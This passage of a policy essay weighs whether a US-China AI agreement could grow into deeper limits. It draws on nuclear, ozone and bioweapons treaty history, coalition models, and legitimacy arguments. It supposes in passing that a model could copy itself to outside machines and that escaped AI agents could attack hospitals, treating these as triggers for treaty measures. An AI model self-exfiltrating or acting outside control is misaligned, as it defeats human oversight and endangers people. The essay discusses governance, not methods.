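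| Cost of restraint | Countries that join | Total gain | Gain if all five restrained themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 14 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All countries join only when there is little to gain from cooperating. In a more detailed example from Barrett's report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut. Three sign the agreement, and they achieve about 12 per cent of the improvement that full cooperation would bring.

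The result is much better if only two countries, say the United States and China, can build dangerous systems. Suppose restraint again takes 4 points from the country that practices it and gives each country 3. Both join, and no outsider can undo what they achieve. This is a good reason to begin with those two governments rather than trying to get a hundred countries to sign.

But Barrett assumes in this version that members keep their promises, so it shows who would join but not how to prevent cheating. He also treats restraint as a benefit to everyone, whereas a country outside an AI agreement could use its rivals' restraint to overtake them. And the United States and China may not dominate for long. If three more countries learned to build such systems, the two would be back in the five-country game, with three developers outside the agreement.

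Later models give small coalitions more scope to grow. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) shows that a coalition can start small and become large if its members cooperate only partly. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) finds that a small coalition may choose a short-term agreement in the hope of attracting more members before the next one.

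Harstad also describes a way for modest agreements to backfire. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so negotiators give it a tougher target. Countries that foresee this invest less before the talks, and a series of short agreements can leave them worse off than having no agreement. A government expecting talks on a training cap might similarly delay work on safer alternatives to argue for a looser cap.

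### From the test ban to SALT

Nuclear arms control is the usual example of small agreements leading to larger ones. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests, but their governments could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need. In August 1963, weeks after Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests everywhere except underground. They did not need inspections for this ban because each could detect most of the forbidden tests from outside the others' territory.

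The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in July 1968 and committed its members to negotiate an end to the arms race. On the day it opened for signature, Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would hold talks on limiting strategic missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. They produced the SALT agreements of May 1972, one of which limited missile defences while the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites that counted launchers and set up a commission to handle complaints.

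The test ban probably helped bring about the talks by showing that the two governments could negotiate and keep a nuclear agreement. But satellites had made it possible to count launchers during the 1960s, and the Soviet Union had largely caught up in missiles, which gave the United States a new reason to want a freeze. Those changes might have led to talks without the test ban.

The partial test ban also substituted for a complete one. Once testing moved underground, radioactive fallout declined and public protest faded with it. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not open a complete ban for signature until 1996, and it has still not taken effect.

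Downs and colleagues consider the SALT agreements shallow, too. The United States was not building any new land-based launchers when it accepted the freeze, and the second agreement, in 1979, allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. The START treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40 per cent, but by then the Soviet political system was collapsing. So one agreement did follow another, but for most of the Cold War they constrained the two governments only slightly.

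### Ozone and climate

The ozone agreements grew faster and became much deeper. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to study the ozone layer and share information about it, but did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals responsible, by the end of the century. In June 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs.

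Several parts of the protocol made this easier. Expert panels had to report at least every four years, and members could tighten the cuts by vote without ratifying a new treaty. Developing countries got extra time and, from 1990, money. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out. It also helped that chemical companies were developing replacements.

Barrett doubts that the treaty deserves much of the credit. In *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter of his 1995 FAO report, he cites an American government estimate that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion if other countries took part, or $1,373 billion if none did. By that estimate, the United States had good reason to act even without a treaty. In his later article, he says the protocol was more useful for bringing in poorer countries and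 stopping CFC production from moving to countries outside it.

Diplomats followed the same pattern for climate change, agreeing on a general convention in 1992 and a protocol with binding targets in Kyoto in 1997. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions kept rising. Replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing CFCs, and Barrett notes that Kyoto had nothing like Montreal's trade penalties for countries that stayed out. The comparison suggests that starting with research and general principles is not enough to make cooperation grow.

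### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, placed a broad ban on biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

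Members of the Biological Weapons Convention reviewed it roughly every five years from 1980. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories, but many sent nothing. Negotiations on inspections began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheating but could expose companies' secrets, and critics could make the same argument against AI inspections.

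| | Nuclear arms | Ozone | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agreement | August 1963 | March 1985 | April 1972 |
| Next major step | Launcher freeze, May 1972 | CFC cuts, September 1987 | No agreement on inspections |
| Time between them | 8 years 9 months | 2 years 6 months | – |
| Measurement | Satellites | Atmospheric instruments and production figures | Voluntary declarations |
| Cheap substitutes | Permitted tests and weapons | Replacement chemicals | None for research that also has peaceful uses |
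| Rewards for joining | Limits on the rival | Money, extra time and trade | A vague promise of scientific cooperation |

The agreements that grew and the one that stalled all had regular reviews. A clearer difference is that the ones that grew had better measurement, which matters because a review can achieve little if nobody knows who is complying. Cheap substitutes for CFCs let companies give them up, but cheap substitutes for what the arms agreements restricted, such as underground tests and extra warheads, let the superpowers keep competing within the rules.

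### Cases nobody remembers

These histories are famous partly because of how they ended. A fair test would take every agreement that began with an exchange of information, count how many led to binding limits, and compare that share with the share for similar problems where states had signed nothing. If 20 out of 100 led to limits in both groups, the early agreements would have made no difference.

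Nobody has run exactly that test, but less famous cases give the stepping-stone hypothesis little support. Downs examined 21 environmental agreements and doubted that they reliably moved states towards deeper cooperation. The FAO chapter quotes the scholar Lynton Caldwell, who found that fisheries agreements had done better at research than at regulation. One Mediterranean agreement, for instance, helped countries study fish together but did not manage the catch.

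Caldwell's exception was the fur seal treaty of 1911, which was strict from the beginning. The group did not need to start with a weaker agreement because it was small and its members had a lot to lose. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned hunting seals at sea, and Canada and Japan received part of the catch on land as compensation. Each country could search the others' ships, and any of them could end the whole treaty after an unresolved violation.

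### Designing an AI agreement to grow

The two governments could review their incident channel every six months, counting the warnings sent, how long each took, and how many incidents came to light in other ways. If the channel carried two warnings in a year when journalists uncovered twelve incidents, politicians would find it hard to claim the problem was under control. The reviewers could also be allowed to add new kinds of incident without a new agreement, just as Montreal's members could tighten their cuts without one.

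The governments could also agree in advance on triggers for stronger measures. For example, if a joint test showed that a model could copy itself to outside machines, both would start giving notice of training runs above 10^26 FLOP within 30 days. They would then not have to negotiate the response during a crisis, though either could still refuse to carry it out.

The trigger for a restriction should not depend on a government's own reports. Suppose that reporting an accident gains a government 2 points by preventing a misunderstanding, but has a 50 per cent chance of triggering a restriction that loses it 5 points. The expected value of reporting is then −0.5, so the government stays silent. Basing the trigger on joint tests, or on events that the other side can observe for itself, would avoid this problem.

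Verification work should start at once, as it did in Geneva in 1958. American and Chinese engineers could test network taps on a small cluster that contained no company's models. They would learn which devices both governments might trust, without either government promising to limit anything.

Rewards and substitutes are harder to supply. Other countries might join in return for warnings about incidents that affected them, but China would probably want chips, which Congress may refuse to let Trump offer. Specialised systems for medicine or engineering could do some of the work of frontier models, but they would not provide the advantage of having the most capable model. AI therefore has no real equivalent of the new chemicals that replaced CFCs.

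### Whether there is time

If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, it would fall about 15-fold in the time between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and about 16,000-fold in the time between the test ban and SALT. A limit set at the start of that second period would be useless by its end.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 15 per cent chance that someone builds a system nobody can control. The chance of avoiding this is about 67 per cent over two and a half years, but only about 24 per cent over eight years and nine months. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 2 per cent would calculate about 84 per cent for the longer period and could reasonably be patient.

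Governments could save time by working on several steps at once, which the staged draft treaty only partly does. The ozone negotiators already had a convention and a group of experts when the Antarctic hole alarmed the public, and they agreed on cuts 28 months later. AI negotiators could similarly draft a limit and test the devices for checking it while the incident channel was still new. If a serious accident then changed leaders' minds, they could act within months. Even if no limit followed, the network taps could help each government check the other's account of an incident.

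## Is it fair to people and states with no say?

The United States and China could agree on a limit much faster alone than with the other 191 members of the United Nations. But people in the other countries would live with the result too, so the two governments would have to justify it to them.

Perfect justice is too much to ask of any agreement. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a lower standard, legitimacy. An international institution is legitimate if it has the right to make rules and attach penalties to breaking them. People disagree about what justice requires, and progress towards it depends on working institutions, so rejecting every institution that falls short would hinder that progress.

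Buchanan and Keohane don't think states' consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. A government that abuses its own citizens can't consent on their behalf, and a weak state may sign only because staying out would do it too much harm. Even democracies tend to disregard the interests of foreigners, who can't vote. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights. China is not a democracy, so by this standard a US-China treaty that made rules for everyone would need support from other democracies, such as Japan and Germany.

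### Three criteria

Under Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of minimal moral acceptability, an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, subsistence and freedom from slavery. An incident channel easily meets this criterion, but a treaty would not if its members regularly enforced it by imprisoning researchers' families or cutting off a country's food.

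Comparative benefit means that an institution provides something people could not otherwise get. The institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do much better and switching to it would not be too burdensome. Someone who objects that a UN treaty would be fairer than a US-China limit therefore has to show that governments could conclude the treaty in time.

An institution has integrity if its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's main example of failure is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq, while under sanctions, sell oil to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. An AI inspectorate would also lack integrity if it searched Brazilian laboratories thoroughly but overlooked violations in American ones. The draft superintelligence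 treaty could allow this, because the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

The arrangement in the earlier example, where the two powers bar everyone else from training large systems, would also lack integrity. Its stated purpose would be to prevent dangerous AI, while the two powers kept building the most powerful systems.

Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution that fails a criterion may still deserve support if the alternatives are grim enough and the institution has the means and will to improve. Anyone who expects uncontrolled AI development to end in disaster could use this exception to excuse a good deal of unfairness. A government could also do so by merely claiming to expect disaster.

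### Countries outside the talks

Most countries have had no part in the main international efforts to govern AI. The earlier figure of 118 countries outside all seven prominent non-UN initiatives comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The seven included the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul safety summits, and the countries left out were mostly in Africa and Asia:

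| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 | 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |

Only seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, but this is weak evidence of exclusion because one initiative was a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The 118 figure is better evidence, although it predates China's WAICO, whose founders were mostly African and Asian states.

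In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that grew out of the Advisory Body's recommendations, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments and others discuss policy at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

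Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May 2027. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must also lead talks among governments to agree on priorities for governing AI. That could be difficult, since the first co-chairs reported continuing disagreement about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance.

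States are taking more interest in AI. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from about 50 the year before (*A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*). They spoke before a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held on 23 November. The organisers did not intend to negotiate rules there. UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the summit to urge states to create a framework for managing AI risks by the following year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

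Smaller states can now get independent scientific advice and question the major powers in public, but they can't amend an agreement between Washington and Beijing. They also have little influence in the Security Council, the UN's most powerful body. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* complained that when the Council discussed AI's existential risks, nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke except the representatives of member states. The article argued that the Council should have considered a proposal from Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries. That proposal included an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

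Speed is a good reason for Washington and Beijing to negotiate without other states if the agreement restricts only the two of them, since they do not need Kenya's permission, for example, to restrain their own companies. They would need a much better reason to restrain Kenyan companies without Kenya's consent.

### Two classes of state

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty openly gives some states more rights than others. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. Every other member had to renounce them and accept international inspections. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five agreed to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

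India has always refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, but about 190 states have signed up. Many had a good reason to accept unequal terms, because a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours don't have them either. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons has fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s, mostly through American and Russian cuts, but all five of the treaty's nuclear powers still have some. The treaty was due to last 25 years, and the other members lost much of their bargaining power in 1995, when they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

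The draft superintelligence treaty is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would accept the same cap as everyone else. Their companies would also give up the most, since few others can afford to train a frontier model.

Countries would have unequal control over the exemptions. Suppose a group of Indian hospitals wanted to train a model to read medical scans, using three times the permitted computation. The United States or China could veto the project, and India would have no vote unless the Executive Council had admitted it as a member. Companies could also keep running the models they already had, so the countries that led when the treaty took effect would keep much of their advantage.

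### Medicines that arrive late

A halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI. Suppose, for illustration, that such AI would save two million lives a year through better medicine, and that a halt delayed this by ten years. Twenty million people would die who could have been saved. With about 8.3 billion people in the world, the halt would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by about 0.24 percentage points to save as many lives on average.

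That reduction is small if the risk is 10 per cent and a halt would cut it in half. But if the risk is only 0.1 per cent, even removing it completely would save 8.3 million lives on average, fewer than would be lost because of the halt. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for a halt. It also assumes that the halt works.

An average doesn't show who bears the losses, either. If a halt delays a treatment, a patient who dies without it in the third year gets little in return. Patients in countries with few doctors might lose the most, and their governments would probably have had no part in the decision to halt.

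Supporters can reply that a carefully written halt would preserve many of the benefits. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and would exempt safe systems built for particular purposes. How much this helps depends on whether medical progress needs general-purpose models more capable than today's, which nobody knows. Rich countries could also compensate poorer ones during a halt by paying for existing vaccines and clinics. That would save lives without new AI, though it wouldn't help a patient whose disease only a new treatment could cure.

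### Surveillance, sanctions and force

Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse the draft treaty's monitoring powers. They note that governments already have similar powers over nuclear plants and research, and suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal authority, transparency and control by several countries.

Those safeguards are more believable in a country with independent courts. Elsewhere, security services could use compulsory interviews to find out which scientists criticised the government, then claim to be enforcing the treaty. Inspectors could reduce this danger by keeping their interview records from the police and letting researchers appeal to a body outside their country. A government could watch its scientists without a treaty, but the treaty would give it an excuse and perhaps foreign help.

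Coercing states that never joined is harder to justify. Refusing to sell them advanced chips is the mildest option, since a country has no general right to buy another's technology. Broad sanctions can harm people who had no influence over their government's decision. The UN set up its Oil-for-Food programme partly because sanctions threatened Iraqis with malnutrition. An AI agreement whose sanctions caused hunger would violate one of the basic rights in Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

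The best argument for using force is that a state building an uncontrollable system endangers everyone else, who haven't consented either. On this view, its sovereignty doesn't give it the right to risk other people's lives. But the argument depends on the danger being real. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. A strike on an AI laboratory would rest on a prediction about what its work will lead to, which is even harder to check than a claim about existing weapons. Before using force, the coalition should at least publish its evidence and let independent scientists examine it, unless waiting would plainly make the strike pointless.

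### Deals with repressive governments

An agreement that covers the leading developers must include China, whose government imprisons dissidents and has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit offers a way to judge such deals in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009). He argues that political compromises are usually good, especially when they bring peace, and that shabby compromises are bad but can be worth making. He thinks the only compromises that are always wrong are rotten ones, which establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one that combines cruelty with humiliation.

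A compromise can be rotten because of the other party. Margalit thinks this is true of the Munich Agreement of 1938, mainly because Britain and France made it with Hitler, whose regime attacked the idea that all humans deserve to be treated as human. A compromise can also be rotten because of its terms. Margalit considers many signers of the US Constitution admirable, but it protected slavery and required free states to return people who had escaped. He adds that most rotten compromises are made at the expense of a third party. At Munich this was Czechoslovakia, whose representatives travelled there but could not present their case.

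Margalit does not rule out every deal with a brutal government. A review in Commonweal notes that he finds compromise with Stalin more acceptable than compromise with Hitler, and another in The National raises the wartime alliance with Stalin as a challenge to the West's moral record. For most governments, then, the question is what the agreement would help them do. Margalit's lecture does not discuss AI, so the verdicts below are inferences from his test:

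| Term of an AI agreement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about escaped AI agents | Acceptable | They protect people without helping a government repress anyone |
| Chips in return for inspections | Possibly shabby | The government could use some of the chips for surveillance |
| Systems designed to help police round up a persecuted minority | Rotten | They would directly maintain cruelty and humiliation |
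| Returning whistleblowers to a government that would torture them | Rotten | It resembles returning people who had escaped slavery |

Negotiators could plausibly face the last of these if Beijing refused to sign unless other countries returned researchers who had been given asylum for exposing violations.

Margalit says states must avoid rotten compromises "come what may", which is hard to accept if refusing one would raise the risk of human extinction. He argues that inhuman regimes undermine the basis of morality, but extinction would leave nobody to be moral. When an audience member asked about governments with nuclear weapons, he said that a deal with an inhuman regime might be permissible under coercion, and that he had no general rule. The dilemma may seldom arise for AI, because neither a warning channel nor a limit on training requires anyone to build tools for persecution or hand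 over whistleblowers.

### Can refusing to cooperate be justified?

Governments that reject an agreement also impose the consequences on people who have no say. A UN press release quoted by IISD warned that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say". About 6.5 billion people live outside the United States and China. If racing raises the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, the expected toll among them is 65 million deaths. They may also benefit from faster progress, but nobody has asked whether they would accept the risk in return.

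A government that sincerely fears a rival would cheat could be justified in refusing an unverified cap on training, but not in withholding a warning from a country whose hospitals an escaped AI agent is attacking. A government also has little basis for complaining that limits are impossible to verify if it has refused to fund research into verifying them.

A government could also say that the danger is unproven. The UN panel acknowledged this difficulty but said it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua. The panel's first thematic report, on AI agents, urged governments to introduce protections without waiting for a full scientific explanation, according to *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi* on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid. That is a good argument for incident reports and safety tests, which would do little harm if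 the fears proved exaggerated. It is a weaker argument for a halt lasting decades, because an unnecessary halt could result in millions of deaths.

### Making a two-power agreement easier to defend

The two powers could start alone but publish conditions under which any other state could join. If they wanted to make rules for other countries, they should give those countries votes, perhaps through seats for each region. A small group could still handle emergencies, since dozens of governments could not decide within hours whether to stop a training run.

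Washington and Beijing should also publish their reasons. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to justify their most important policies publicly and give critics time to respond, but they accept that openness can harm negotiations, because negotiators tend to take tougher positions when the public is watching. The two governments could therefore negotiate in private, then explain why they chose a particular threshold or vetoed an exemption. They could do this without revealing a software flaw or a model's weights.

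Outsiders would have more reason to support the agreement if they shared its benefits. The two governments could promise to warn any country affected by an incident, whether or not it had joined, and to help poorer countries test AI systems. Some of the institutions for this already exist. Guterres said in Barbados that a UN-supported network for building countries' AI skills had 27 centres, and that he had proposed a global fund, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

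Any restrictions should expire unless members renew them. Margalit accepts that justice sometimes has to wait, but not for longer than a generation. He argues that people may choose to sacrifice their own prospects for their children, but nobody may impose that choice on them. A halt also protects the people living under it, so it isn't purely a sacrifice for the future, but a halt lasting decades would need their renewed agreement. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, restrictions would instead continue until both founders agreed to lift them.

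A serious drawback of an expiry date is that companies could stockpile chips and plan to race as soon as the limit ended. Members could reduce that risk by voting on renewal at least a year in advance and by continuing to track chips even if the limit lapsed.

Before each renewal, independent scientists should assess whether the restrictions are still necessary and who bears the burden. The UN panel could do this, though the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The panel would also need inspection results and test records that Washington and Beijing might prefer to keep secret. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car, so the buyer can reasonably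 assume that something is wrong with it.
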